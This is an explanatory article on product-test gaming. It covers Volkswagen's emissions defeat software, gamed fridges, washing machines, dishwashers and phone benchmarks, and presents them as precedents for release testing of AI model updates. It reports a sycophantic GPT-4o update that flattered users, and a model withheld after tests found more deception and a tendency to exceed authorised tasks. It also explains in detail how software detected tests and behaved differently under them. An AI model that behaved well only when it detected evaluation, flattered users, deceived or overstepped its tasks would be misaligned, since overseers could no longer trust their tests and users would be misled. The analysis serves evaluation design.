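# Volkswagen's emissions cheating and phone benchmark cheating as precedents for testing AI model updates

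## What does it mean to game a product test?

Gaming a product test means improving a product's test result without a matching improvement in normal use. In the best-known case, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen on 18 September 2015 of evading its emissions tests. Software in the company's diesel cars detected the official test and cleaned the exhaust properly only while the test ran. Contag, Li and colleagues report in *How They Did It*, an analysis of that software, that some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides (NOx, a group of harmful exhaust gases) in ordinary driving.

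Phone makers did something similar with less at stake. Samsung, Huawei, HTC and Oppo sold phones that ran faster when they detected a benchmark app, which runs fixed workloads and reports a score. Developers of AI models may now face a related problem. They often revise the models behind their products (OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year), and they test each update before users get it. How well the car and phone cases apply to those tests depends on what a test can predict and how a maker can make that prediction unreliable.

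### What a test can predict

A compliance test is a fixed procedure whose result decides whether a firm may sell, rank or release a product. It covers a few conditions, and people use the result to predict how the product will behave in others. In the main US emissions test for cars, the FTP-75, a driver follows a prescribed schedule of speeds for 1,877 seconds. The car covers 17.77 km at an average of about 34 km/h, with frequent stops to simulate city driving. The regulator uses this half-hour test to infer what the model will emit over years of commuting, motorway driving and cold weather.

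The inference works only if the car behaves much the same on the road as in the test. *Real-World Exhaust Emissions from Modern Diesel Cars* (Franco, Posada Sánchez and colleagues, 2014) lists road gradients, hard acceleration, air conditioning, traffic and weather among the factors missing from the laboratory test.

Organisations nevertheless have good reasons to fix test conditions in advance and publish them. A laboratory that repeats a test next month should get nearly the same result (repeatability), and so should a different laboratory (reproducibility). Without both, a regulator could not hold two carmakers to the same limit, and a buyer could not compare two fridges. Publication also lets an independent party run the test and check the figure. Standards for household appliances therefore prescribe artificial dust for vacuum cleaners, set loads of laundry for washing machines and a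 standard video for televisions. But this also makes the tests predictable. Graulich, Rüdenauer and colleagues point out in *Circumvention of EU ecodesign and energy labelling regulation and standards* that the more specific the prescribed conditions are, the higher the risk that a manufacturer designs a product to detect or exploit them.

A difference between results in the laboratory and at home is therefore not, by itself, evidence of gaming. The European energy test for fridges involves no door openings, so any manufacturer's fridge will use more electricity in a busy kitchen than the figure on its label. Graulich and colleagues call this missing representativeness and blame the standard for it. Gaming requires the maker to do something that improves the test result without a matching improvement in normal use.

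### Three forms of gaming

Household appliances show the forms of gaming more simply than cars do, partly because the diesel scandal prompted the European Union to fund a search for it. The resulting ANTICSS project bought 24 appliance models and tested them by both the official standards and slightly altered ones. Oeko-Institut's *Closing all roads to circumvention of EU ecodesign and energy labelling legislation* (2021) reports that six of the 24 showed some kind of circumvention, the project's term for gaming. The project had picked models it already suspected, so that proportion can't be applied to the whole market.

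**The product detects the test.** In 2007 and 2009, LG registered energy labels in Australia that rated several refrigerators at 738 kWh a year. The fridges had an energy-saving mode that, according to CyberShack's *LG To Compensate Consumers*, came on after nobody had opened the door for a sustained period. That happens when a household is away on holiday, and also in a test laboratory. *LG fridges*, by the Australian consumer group Choice, explains that the star rating on the label came from the fridge running in this mode. Choice had found the problem in routine testing. The fridges needed about 20 per cent more power than advertised, and Dynamic Business' *LG offers refund over fridge power consumption lies* quotes LG's marketing director as denying that the company had deliberately broken the law. LG promised the Australian competition regulator, the ACCC, that it would disable any energy-saving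 feature during future tests.

The fridge reacted to a condition that was present in the test but rare in daily life. This was enough to make its label misleading, even though the fridge could not distinguish a laboratory from an empty house. Volkswagen's software used more signals, including time and distance travelled, and matched them much more closely to the official test cycle.

**The maker tunes the product only for the conditions tested.** The European standard for washing machines called for runs at full load and at half load. One machine in the ANTICSS tests had a rated capacity of 10 kg, so its official loads were 10 kg and 5 kg. The project's laboratory ran the same 60 °C programme at other weights as well:

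| Load (kg) | Energy per wash (kWh) | Load used in the official test? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | no |
| 4 | 0.63 | no |
| 5 | 0.55 | yes |
| 6 | 0.95 | no |
| 6.5 | 0.92 | no |
| 8 | 0.88 | no |
| 10 | 0.81 | yes |

One extra kilogram of washing raised the machine's energy use by more than 70 per cent, and a 6 kg load used more energy than a 10 kg load. Oeko-Institut considered two explanations. The machine might be efficient at loads around 5 kg and 10 kg, in which case households washing those weights would benefit too. Or it might have a sensor that detects the exact test loads, which would put it among the products that recognise the test. The project could not tell which from its measurements and classed the machine as "borderline to circumvention". This ambiguity makes tuning hard to judge from outside, and courts have had similar trouble agreeing on what counts as a "defeat device",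 the legal term for a part or program that weakens a car's emissions controls outside the test.

**The specimen tested differs from the one sold.** A dishwasher in the same project had a declared capacity of 16 place settings. To fit them in, the laboratory had to remove the third rack, split the cutlery basket in two and put the halves in different places, following instructions that the manufacturer gave to laboratories but left out of the customer's manual. With all its fittings in place, as sold, the machine held 12. Energy use per place setting rose from 47.2 to 60.9 watt-hours, and water use from 0.68 to 0.91 litres. The efficiency class was A+++ either way, so the manufacturer gained a higher capacity figure on the label. Oeko-Institut classed this as outright circumvention, its only such verdict among the 24 models.

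A cruder way to do the same thing is to send the laboratory a "golden sample", a unit chosen or built to do unusually well. Oeko-Institut treats golden samples as legally distinct from circumvention, but the harm to the buyer is much the same, because the laboratory has measured something the shop does not sell. A manufacturer could also program a machine to run efficiently for its first cycles, when an inspector might test it, and then change its behaviour permanently. The project listed this as a possible method but did not test any machines for it.

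### The tests for cars, phones and AI updates

A carmaker needs official approval, called certification in the United States and type approval in Europe, before it can sell a new model. Approval depends on tests of sample vehicles. The car stays in place with its wheels turning on rollers, called a chassis dynamometer, while a driver follows the test cycle and instruments analyse the exhaust. The regulator compares the emissions with a legal limit. In the United States, the EPA sets national limits and California sets its own, which some other states also use. Euro 6, the European standard in force when the scandal broke, allowed a diesel car 80 milligrams of NOx per kilometre. A car that fails cannot legally go on sale, so the maker has a strong reason to pass the test.

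Phone benchmarks have no such force. They are private rankings, run by companies that publish an app and list devices by score. UL Solutions, the company behind the benchmarks 3DMark and PCMark, has no pass mark for phones, and makers can still sell a phone that scores low. Its *Benchmark Rules and Guidelines* require a phone to run the benchmark "as if it were any other application". A maker may speed up its chips as much as it likes, as long as the extra speed applies to all apps all the time. If UL finds that a phone model singles out the benchmark, the heaviest penalty it can impose is to move the model to the bottom of the list without a score. The maker can appeal or change the software.

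A release gate is a set of tests that an AI model update must pass before it goes to users. The developer usually designs the tests, runs them and interprets the results. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one such gate. Offline evaluations measure the model on fixed sets of tasks in areas such as mathematics, coding and chat, and the company treats the scores as a "proxy" for how useful the model will be. In-house experts talk to the model and judge its behavior. Some safety evaluations can block a launch, but in 2025 these dealt mostly with malicious users, and OpenAI used its deception tests mainly to track progress. Finally, a small number of users try the update in an A/B test, and the company looks at their ratings and how they use the model.

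OpenAI published this account because an update had passed its pre-launch checks and then caused problems. On 25 April 2025 it finished rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. Its offline scores had looked good, and trial users had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the update anyway. It began to withdraw the update on 28 April, and has since promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

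By contrast, OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it would not release its GPT-6.1 Astra model, Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the model's predecessor and a tendency to go beyond authorised tasks, according to Rai (2026) in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. A developer's own release standard can therefore stop a product planned for launch within weeks, but OpenAI set that standard itself and could have changed it.

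### Measuring the gap

One ratio makes the three settings comparable:

gap = result in use ÷ result under test

A gap of 1 means the test result matched normal use exactly. Suppose a diesel car emits 40 mg of NOx per kilometre on the rollers and 600 mg on the road, against a limit of 80. It passes the test at half the limit, but its gap is 600 ÷ 40, or 15.

Emissions researchers more often quote the conformity factor, which is the road figure divided by the legal limit. For the invented car it is 600 ÷ 80, or 7.5. The conformity factor measures how far the car exceeds the limit on the road, while the gap measures how badly the test predicted its road emissions. A car that emitted 40 mg on the rollers and 60 mg on the road would have a gap of 1.5 and a conformity factor of 0.75, so its road emissions would be higher than its test result but still within the limit.

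The invented conformity factor of 7.5 is plausible. Franco and colleagues pooled road measurements from 15 modern diesel cars and found an average of 7.1, ranging from 1.0 for the best car to 25.4 for the worst. Another white paper from the same research organisation, the ICCT, gave a lower average of 4.5 for Euro 6 diesels.

European law also uses "conformity factor" for the excess it permits in official road tests. ICCT (2016) gives the permitted NOx factor for new diesel models as 2.1 by September 2017 and 1.5 by January 2020. A car with a measured factor of 1.8 would have met the earlier allowance but not the later one.

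A high gap is bad for emissions, but a low gap is bad for phone scores, because more points are better. A phone that scored 5,000 when it recognised the benchmark and 4,000 when it ran the same work as an ordinary app would have a gap of 4,000 ÷ 5,000, or 0.8. The choice of what to count matters even more for AI models. If an update gives a harmful answer to 1 prompt in 100 under test and to 5 in 100 in use, the gap is 5 when counting harmful answers but 95 ÷ 99, or about 0.96, when counting acceptable ones. The second figure makes the model appear to behave almost the same in both settings. Counting failures is more useful where failures cause the damage.

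A large gap between test and real-world results does not establish its cause. Franco and colleagues traced much of the NOx in their road data to spikes that lasted a few seconds, when a car climbed a hill, accelerated on a ramp or pulled away from a standstill, or when its exhaust system went through a routine cleaning phase. These spikes can occur without software that detects a test. To distinguish gaming from an unrepresentative standard, the ANTICSS laboratories kept the official procedure and changed only the condition they suspected, such as the weight of the laundry. They investigated further when the result changed by more than the tolerance that regulators allow for measurement error. The project did not establish that its altered tests were repeatable and reproducible, so a suspicious result gave inspectors a reason to investigate but could not serve as a legal finding.

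## How did Volkswagen's cars know they were being tested?

Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised tests by comparing how far they had travelled with how long they had been moving. Any car that follows an official test cycle covers nearly the same distance in the same time. The engine control unit, the computer that runs the engine and its exhaust treatment, stored this pattern of distance and time for several official tests. While a trip matched one of the patterns, the car cleaned its exhaust well enough to pass. Once the trip matched none of them, the control unit changed its settings and the car emitted far more NOx.

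A carmaker gains from such a switch only if cleaning the exhaust has drawbacks on the road. In a diesel engine, it uses more fuel, takes up space and wears out parts.

### The price of removing NOx

An ordinary petrol engine burns fuel and air that have already mixed. A diesel engine compresses air alone and then injects the fuel, so the two mix only as they ignite. Because they mix unevenly, some of the fuel burns incompletely and leaves soot. Nitrogen and oxygen from the air also combine in the hot cylinder to form NOx. The law limits both pollutants, and some of the measures that lower one raise the other. Contag and colleagues describe the equipment that carmakers use to control them.

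Exhaust gas recirculation (EGR) feeds some of the exhaust back into the engine's intake. This cools combustion, which greatly reduces NOx but produces more soot. A filter in the exhaust pipe catches the soot and gradually clogs, so about every 500 km the engine has to burn it clean, which takes 10 to 15 minutes at a high exhaust temperature. A car that makes only short trips may never get hot enough, and then a warning lamp comes on and the owner has to take it for a faster drive. Soot also wears the filter out. New York's attorney general alleged that Volkswagen's filter would last only 50,000 miles at normal load, although the company had to meet a 120,000-mile standard. Less recirculation on the road meant less soot and a longer-lasting filter.

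A NOx trap is a catalyst that stores NOx from the exhaust. It fills up within 30 to 300 seconds. To empty it, the engine runs for 2 to 10 seconds on a mixture with extra fuel, which makes the stored NOx react and leave the catalyst. Emptying the trap uses more fuel and produces more soot, which ends up in the same filter.

Urea injection (selective catalytic reduction) removes more NOx than a trap does, and makers usually fit it to engines of three litres and above. The system sprays a solution of urea and water, sold as AdBlue, into the exhaust, where a catalyst uses it to break down the NOx. The drawback is that somebody has to refill the tank of solution. In the statement of facts attached to its 2017 plea agreement with the US Department of Justice, Volkswagen admitted that engineers at its subsidiary Audi had set the company's three-litre cars to inject less urea on the road than in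 the test. Proper dosing would have required a bigger tank, which would have left a smaller boot, and more frequent servicing.

Volkswagen's older two-litre cars in the United States had NOx traps and the newer ones had urea injection, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. Volkswagen told regulators that all three generations had a second set of engine settings, meant to run only during certification tests.

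### How the software recognised a test

The engineers called the function that recognized a test the "acoustic condition". It was ostensibly a way to control the sound of the engine, according to UC San Diego's *Researchers find computer code that Volkswagen used to cheat emissions tests* (2017). Audi had used an earlier form of it. *Gutachten für KBA über AUDI-Akustikfunktion* (2017), an expert report for Germany's motor vehicle authority, the Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt, covers Audi V6 diesels of model years 2004 to 2008. In these cars, the function reduced NOx when active by altering fuel injection and exhaust gas recirculation.

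The supplier Bosch built the control unit and wrote its software. Carmakers then adapted it to each model by filling in numbers, such as temperature limits and the points of the stored curves. Contag and colleagues worked out the logic from Bosch's technical documents and from the code. The function produces one value, which is 1 for a test and 0 for normal driving, and it arrives at that value as follows:

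1. When the engine starts, the software checks that the coolant, fuel and oil are between −50 and 140 °C and that the air pressure is at least 795 hectopascals. If so, it sets the value to 1.
2. Once the car exceeds a set speed, a clock starts. The software also tracks the distance covered since the start of the trip.
3. For each test cycle on file, the software looks up two curves. One gives the smallest distance that a car following the cycle could have covered by that moment, and the other gives the largest.
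4. If the actual distance falls outside the two curves, the software rules out that test cycle for the rest of the trip, even if the car later drifts back between them.
5. When it has ruled out every cycle on file, it sets the value to 0. The value can return to 1 only at another engine start.

Nearly every trip outside high mountains met the starting conditions and so began in test mode, because nobody drives with oil at −50 °C and 795 hectopascals is roughly the air pressure 2,000 metres above sea level. Press accounts in 2015 listed air pressure among the signals that revealed a test, but the firmware that Contag and colleagues examined distinguished tests from ordinary driving mainly by comparing distance with time.

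Distance is convenient for detecting the test because the driver's small errors above and below the prescribed speed largely cancel out in the total. The gap between the two curves allows for the remaining error. The software calculates distance from the turning wheels, so it works even though the car stays in place on the rollers. An expert statement to the German parliament by Boenninger describes the function as using the distance covered by one axle or both.

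In versions of Bosch's software from before May 2007, Contag and colleagues found only cruder conditions for leaving test mode, including a time limit that started when the driver first pressed the accelerator far enough and a limit on the number of engine revolutions. The May 2007 version added curves for five test cycles. By early 2009 there were seven, and later firmware had room for ten.

The software assumed the car was being tested unless it found evidence otherwise, because wrongly leaving test mode was the worse mistake for Volkswagen. A car that switched to road mode on the rollers could have failed certification, while one that stayed in test mode on the road used more fuel or collected more soot. General Motors had relied on the same asymmetry in the 1990s. Its Cadillacs ran on a richer fuel mixture whenever the air conditioning was on, which pushed carbon monoxide above the limit.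 Laboratories at the time tested cars with the air conditioning off, so a running air conditioner ruled out a test. When it was off, the car might have been in a laboratory, so it used the cleaner mixture. General Motors paid an $11 million fine and had to recall the cars.

### An ordinary commute

The main US test, the FTP-75 cycle, shows how quickly software can distinguish a normal trip from a test. A car on this cycle covers about 0.57 km a minute on average, and for simplicity we can assume it holds that speed throughout. Suppose a commuter drives for two minutes at 30 km/h through residential streets and then joins a main road at 90 km/h.

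| Minutes since setting off | Distance in the test (km) | Distance on the commute (km) | Commuter's lead (km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.0 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 2.3 | 4.0 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 5.5 | 2.7 |
| 6 | 3.4 | 7.0 | 3.6 |

If the stored curves allowed a car to be 2 km ahead of or behind the cycle, the commuter would leave the band after about 4 minutes and 20 seconds. With a 1 km margin, the commuter would leave it after just over 3 minutes. Both margins are invented, and the real curves varied in width along the cycle, so the exact time would differ from car to car. A car in a traffic jam would leave the band by falling behind. At 10 km/h, it would be 2 km behind after about five minutes.

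The car would stay in test mode until the trip no longer fit any of the test patterns in its firmware. US firmware had curves for the highway test as well as the city test, so a steady 90 km/h might fit the highway curves for some time after it had stopped fitting the city ones.

Then the value drops from 1 to 0, and other parts of the engine software respond without any sign on the dashboard. Many of the engine's settings exist in two versions, and the value selects between them. In the cars that Contag and colleagues studied, it could change how much fuel the engine injected and how much air it was meant to draw in, which determines how much exhaust the EGR system returns.

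Felix Domke, an independent researcher who later worked with Contag's team, studied urea dosing in his own Volkswagen Sharan. In *A Hacker's Look at Dieselgate* (2015), his graph of an interrupted European test shows the dose falling to zero after the car left the test cycle. He cautioned that this did not mean the car never used urea on the road. It did dose urea in road mode, and as far as he could tell, the amount was limited because the software treated the catalyst as too cool. He examined only this car and did not know whether other models worked the same way.

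### The steering-wheel check

By 2012, some of the two-litre cars in the United States were suffering hardware failures. Volkswagen's engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode during ordinary driving and that this was wearing out the exhaust system. The company had not designed the cars to run for long periods with the emissions controls working as they did in the test. According to the account that Volkswagen agreed with the Department of Justice, the engineers then reversed the logic so that the cars started in road mode and switched to test mode when the software detected a test.

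This made a missed test more dangerous to the company, so the engineers activated an additional signal, the angle of the steering wheel. A senior supervisor approved it in April 2013. Volkswagen added it to new cars and then, through a software update in about 2014, to cars already on the road. The company told US regulators and customers that the update would improve the cars.

The software uses the steering wheel to tell rollers from a road. A driver on rollers follows a speed schedule and doesn't need to steer. On a road, turning at a junction or pulling out of a parking space moves the wheel a long way. Contag and colleagues could not obtain Bosch's document for this version, so they reconstructed the check from the code. If the wheel stays more than 20 degrees from straight ahead for over a second, the software rules out the test cycle it is checking for. The one-second delay prevents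 a brief twitch of the wheel or a stray sensor reading from ending test mode.

In the Passat firmware that Contag's team analyzed, the check applied to only three of the ten stored profiles. These three were much looser than the others, and one of them fitted ten different official cycles, including tests from Europe and Japan. A profile that loose would also have fitted a good deal of ordinary driving, so the software needed another way to tell a test from normal use. Domke gave a similar explanation in his statement to the German parliament, calling the check a probable safeguard against false alarms. To his knowledge, Volkswagen had used it only in the United States. Contag's team found it in four sets of Passat firmware from December 2014, but they had identified the car models through spare-parts websites, which is weak evidence of where the cars were sold.

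Volkswagen's new firmware made the test easier for its cars to recognise, at a time when California's regulator was already asking why the company's diesels emitted so much more on the road than on the test rollers.

### Finding the code

Domke had published the first technical account of the function in December 2015, three months after the scandal broke. Software is difficult to read out of a control unit because the chip is protected against it. In a later talk, transcribed on Amara, he described trying repeatedly to get past the protection on one device. Usually the device froze or started normally with its protection intact, but about one attempt in ten left the memory readable.

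Once he had the code from his own car, he plotted the European test cycle against the upper and lower limits in the software, and they lined up, according to The Truth About Cars' *This Is How Volkswagen's Diesel Emissions Cheat Works, According to ECU Hacker* (2015). The software labeled the test settings "normal" and the road settings "alternative", the reverse of what a driver would expect. One condition for the alternative settings was an outside temperature above −3,550 °C, which every trip met because no temperature can fall below about −273 °C.

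Contag and colleagues wanted to know how widespread the function was, but they couldn't take apart hundreds of cars. Instead, they collected firmware, the software stored in the control unit, from Volkswagen's website for repair workshops and from forums where enthusiasts trade files to tune their engines. Running the firmware outside a car would have been hard, so they wrote a program called CurveDiff that uses static analysis, which means it examines code without running it. CurveDiff took about two minutes to analyze an average file, and a test on rollers takes at least a hundred times as long.

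CurveDiff looks for code that uses the same elapsed time to look up two different curves, then compares the distance driven with both results. Few innocent functions would need to do this. When it finds such a pair, it extracts the curves and checks which official test cycles fit between them. Regulators publish those cycles as speeds, so the researchers first converted them into distances. They ignored the last tenth of each cycle because some of the stored curves ended slightly early, when a change in emissions would hardly have affected the test result.

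| Firmware files | Number |
|---|---|
| Submitted to CurveDiff | 963 |
| Analysed successfully | 924 |
| Contained the recognition function | 406 |
| Of those, had at least one active test profile | 333 |
| Of the 406, could change EGR | at least 268 |
| Of the 268, confirmed to change EGR settings | 247 |

The program ran out of time on 20 files and could not process another 19. The 73 files with the function but no active profile had curves that no trip could satisfy, which is how a carmaker switches a profile off. Some April 2013 firmware for the Amarok pickup had such curves.

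### What the code can prove

The curves are strong evidence of intent to recognise a test, because a curve that follows the US city cycle minute by minute has no obvious use except to identify that cycle. Temperature limits or timers can have ordinary engineering reasons, which a manufacturer can use to defend them. The code also shows the effect of the check, since the researchers could trace its result to the EGR settings and read the two alternatives.

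The code doesn't show how much NOx came out of the exhaust. A setting that reduces exhaust gas recirculation might double emissions or multiply them by twenty, depending on the engine, its load and the rest of the exhaust treatment. Finding the actual increase requires measurements on a car. Contag and colleagues also note that other conditions in the software may affect whether the function operates.

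The function appeared in 44 per cent of the successfully analysed files, but this is not an estimate of the share of Volkswagen cars that cheated. The researchers used whatever files they could get from a workshop portal and tuning forums, and a single file may have gone into a few thousand cars or a few hundred thousand. Some of the files with the function date from 2016, after Volkswagen had admitted the cheating. In those files, the recognition code alone is little evidence of cheating, because a repaired car could keep the code and use the same clean settings in both modes.

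CurveDiff also detects only the kind of cheating it was designed to find. It would miss software that recognised a test by speed, engine load or time, such as the timer that the same team found by hand in a Fiat. A file with no match could therefore still contain cheating software. The researchers could not be certain that the documents were authentic, because Bosch did not supply them, but the key parts they checked matched the firmware.

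Domke has nevertheless extended static analysis to many more vehicles since the original scandal. Chaos Computer Club's *10 years of Dieselgate*, which announces a talk he gave with a colleague, deals partly with how to document such software in expert reports that hold up in court.

### The number of cars

Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that 11 million of its diesel cars worldwide contained the software, as reported in Scientific American's *What's Behind VW's Downfall and Secretive Emissions Deals*. U.S. settlements covered only about 590,000 vehicles, from model years 2009 to 2016, according to the EPA. The agency describes the excess NOx as a serious health concern.

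A car that emits 600 mg of NOx per kilometre against a limit of 80 mg, and covers 15,000 km in a year, releases 9 kg instead of the permitted 1.2 kg. Roughly estimated, 11 million such cars would release about 86,000 tonnes a year above the limit. The real total could be well above or below this, because many of the cars fell under an older European standard with a higher limit, and they differed in mileage and in how far they exceeded it. The harm to health also depends on where people drove them. More people breathe NOx released in a crowded street than the same amount released on a rural motorway, and some of it turns into ozone and fine particles that drift far from the road.

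## Why did Volkswagen build the software?

Volkswagen built the software because it wanted to sell diesel cars in the United States, and its engineers could not make one that met the American NOx limit and still attracted enough buyers. The fullest account is the statement of facts that the company agreed to with the Department of Justice in January 2017, as part of its guilty plea. Volkswagen accepted the statement as true and promised not to contradict it in public. But it runs to only 30 pages, replaces names with letters, and uses "supervisor" for senior employees below the Management Board. It is strong evidence of what engineers and their managers did, but it contains hardly any evidence of what the board knew.

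### The plan to sell diesels in America

The affair began in 2005, when Volkswagen decided to promote diesel cars on a large scale in the United States, according to its *Diesel Issue*, a chapter of the company's 2016 annual report. Parloff (2018) explains in *How VW Paid $25 Billion for 'Dieselgate' — and Got Off Easy* that Volkswagen wanted to overtake Toyota as the world's largest carmaker, and that diesels were central to its American sales strategy. Volkswagen called the project US'07 internally.

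The United States set stricter NOx standards in 1998 and gave carmakers until model year 2007 to comply fully. *Dieselgate* (Ramanujam, 2016), a summary of Volkswagen's defence against a shareholder lawsuit, gives the new limit as 31 mg per kilometre, about a sixth of what the European standard Euro 5 allowed. An engine could therefore meet the European standard and still emit several times the American limit.

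By 2006 the supervisors in charge of the new two-litre engine had realised that it could not meet the limit and still attract enough customers. According to Volkswagen's defence statement, the engineers also had to stay within the project's timetable and budget. Volkswagen could have built a clean diesel, but it would have cost more, arrived later or needed more upkeep. The company could have accepted one of those drawbacks or stayed out of the American diesel market. Instead, its engineers borrowed Audi's idea of software with two modes and adapted it to the American tests.

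### The objections

On 17 May 2006 a Volkswagen engineer emailed colleagues that the Audi function was "pure" cycle-beating and in this form could "absolutely not be used for US'07". It is unclear whether he objected to cheating or only to cheating so blatantly. In the data the team was then using, the function was active almost all the time.

That autumn, lower-level engineers objected more clearly. With their supervisors' support, they questioned whether the company should use the software at all and took the matter to the head of engine development for the Volkswagen brand. At a meeting in about November 2006, they explained what the software did. The department head decided to go ahead and told those present, in substance, not to get caught.

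Technical problems revived the dispute in 2007, and the team responsible for meeting US emissions standards argued over the project's direction. On 5 October, after a contentious meeting, the new head of the department let the work continue, although he knew that the cars could pass US emissions tests only with the software. Six weeks later he emailed colleagues photographs of himself with the governor of California at an event where he had promoted the cars as "green diesel".

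Engineers raised the matter again in July 2012 because of the hardware failures that would lead to the steering-wheel check. They used a document to show two senior supervisors, one in engine development and one in quality management, how the software worked. Both supervisors told them to destroy the document. Some employees then objected to the steering-wheel check, which would make the software better at recognising tests, and took the decision to a supervisor, who approved the check.

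Some engineers took their doubts to managers who had the authority to stop the software, but those managers kept it. The Department of Justice account includes no case of an employee telling a regulator about it before August 2015.

### The cover-up

The software would have been useless without false paperwork. Each model year, Volkswagen had to describe its emissions controls to US regulators and certify that its cars met the standards. Its staff described the equipment in detail but left out the software, because they knew regulators would not approve the cars if they disclosed it.

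In March 2014 some Volkswagen employees learned that a university team had measured very high NOx emissions from the company's cars on American roads. Engineers formed a task force to prepare answers for regulators, and supervisors decided to hide the software while appearing to cooperate. In October 2014 Volkswagen staff blamed the results on driving patterns and technical issues. In December the company offered to recalibrate cars during already scheduled service visits. Ramanujam recounts that California's regulator tested cars after the change and found that their emissions were still too high.

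Audi did the same for its three-litre cars. On 24 March 2015 its employees told the Californian regulator that these cars did not have the two-litre cars' problem. The regulator approved the 2016 models the next day.

Regulators were harder to mislead about the two-litre cars, and they threatened not to certify the 2016 models. Volkswagen supervisors approved a script for a meeting in California on 19 August 2015 that would keep the software secret, but an employee ignored it and explained that some cars treated their exhaust differently on the rollers and on the road. The company formally admitted using a defeat device on 3 September, and the EPA made the matter public on 18 September. Volkswagen still denied on 2 November that its three-litre engines contained forbidden software, but Audi conceded 17 days later that they did.

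Meanwhile, employees were destroying evidence. In late August 2015 an in-house lawyer told engineers that an order to preserve documents was about to arrive and that they should check what they had. Several took this as advice to delete them. About 40 Volkswagen and Audi employees deleted thousands of documents, and at least two asked contacts at an outside engineering company to do the same. One supervisor got hold of a hard drive containing managers' emails and later asked his assistant to throw it away. Volkswagen eventually recovered many of the deleted files.

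### What each party stood to gain

The engineers had a fixed launch date and an emissions limit they could not meet within their budget. If they admitted this, the company would lose a project it cared about, and they might immediately damage their careers. A regulator might never discover the cheating, or might take years to do so, and the company would pay most of any fine.

Managers had to deliver sales. Prosecutors in Braunschweig, Germany, allege that defendants in one of the current trials sought the highest possible profits for the company to benefit through salaries and bonuses, according to cash.ch's *Dritter Prozess im VW-Dieselskandal mit fünf Angeklagten*. A manager who took over the engine department after the launch inherited cars that were already illegal. To stop using the software, that manager would have had to explain the cars already on the road, whose number grew every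 year.

The suppliers depended on Volkswagen to different degrees. The outside company whose staff received deletion requests was a Berlin engineering firm whose employees had helped design the software. Volkswagen owned half of the firm and was its largest customer. Bosch, which supplied the engine computers, depended far less on Volkswagen, but it too was selling to a customer that specified what it wanted. If the Bosch documents that Contag and colleagues analysed are authentic, people at Bosch knew that the function could recognise a test cycle, but the documents would not show that they knew Volkswagen would use it to cheat in cars on sale. According to Parloff, prosecutors had linked at least 40 people to the scheme by early 2018, including some at Bosch.

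Volkswagen's rivals also sold diesels as clean. In the United States, the company presented its cars as a match for hybrids such as the Toyota Prius. In Europe, it competed with other diesel makers, whose cars also emitted far more on the road than in the laboratory, and Parloff reports that Volkswagen's European diesels appear to have been no worse. A maker that paid for proper exhaust cleaning would have had higher costs than rivals whose cars passed the same test, and buyers could not have seen the difference.

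### Could the penalties have deterred it?

A firm that treats cheating purely as a matter of money compares its gain per car with the penalty it expects per car. The expected penalty is the probability of detection multiplied by the penalty if the regulator finds out. Cheating pays when

gain per car > probability of detection × penalty per car

Cheating therefore breaks even when the probability of detection equals the gain divided by the penalty. If the firm thinks detection is less likely than that, it expects to profit by cheating.

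The Clean Air Act allowed a penalty of up to $37,500 a car, according to Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. The EPA's first notice covered about 482,000 cars, according to DW, so the maximum total penalty was about $18.1 billion.

The fines companies had actually paid were much smaller. According to Volkswagen's defence statement, the highest previous fine, from 2014, was $100 million for about 1.1 million vehicles, or roughly $91 each. Volkswagen said its advisers had told it to expect a settlement in line with such cases. Four days before the EPA's announcement, Volkswagen's finance chief, Hans Dieter Pötsch, estimated that penalties might come to $172 million, according to a court filing described in The Truth About Cars' *Documents Show Volkswagen CEO Diess Knew About Illegal Devices* (2018).

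The plea agreement contains no figure for Volkswagen's gain, because the Department of Justice calculated the criminal fine from the losses the company caused. The $500 gain per car in the table is an illustrative assumption.

| Penalty the firm expects | Total | Per car | Break-even probability of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same rate as the 2014 fine | $44 million | $91 | none: cheating pays even if detection is certain |
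| Pötsch's estimate | $172 million | $357 | none: cheating pays even if detection is certain |
| Legal maximum | $18.1 billion | $37,500 | 1.3% |

The gain may have been higher than $500 a car. The cars could not have been sold in the United States without the software, so the gain was arguably the entire profit on each car. If that profit was $2,000, the break-even probability under the legal maximum rises to 5.3 per cent.

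That is still a low probability, because the risk of detection accumulates. If regulators had a 5 per cent chance of discovering the software each year, their chance of finding it within seven years of sales would be about 30 per cent, and by then the penalty would apply to every car sold. A firm that expected to pay the legal maximum should therefore have stopped, but a firm that expected to pay $91 a car had no financial reason to.

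This explanation calls for caution for two reasons. First, Volkswagen described the small fines while defending itself against shareholders who accused it of disclosing the problem too late, so it had an interest in showing that the risk had looked minor. Its own task force had told a supervisor in April 2014 that the possible fines per vehicle were substantial. Second, the 2014 fine cannot have influenced the 2006 decision to build the software. The precedents then were older, such as General Motors' $11 million fine and truck engine makers' 1998 settlements. The 2014 fine is better evidence of why Volkswagen kept stalling after regulators started asking questions.

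The company's expectation was badly wrong. By early 2018 it had agreed to pay about $25 billion in the United States for some 580,000 cars, or about $43,000 each. This exceeds the maximum legal penalty because it also includes compensation and buybacks.

### Other explanations

Volkswagen at first blamed a small group of engineers. In its 2016 defence statement, it said they worked in engine development, below the Management Board, but did not name them. This fits how the software began but does not explain why it lasted. The Department of Justice account implicates four successive heads of the Volkswagen brand's engine development between 2005 and 2015. The third later ran all development for the brand, with about 10,000 people under him. These managers knew about the software and approved it, so it was not the work of a rogue group hiding it from them.

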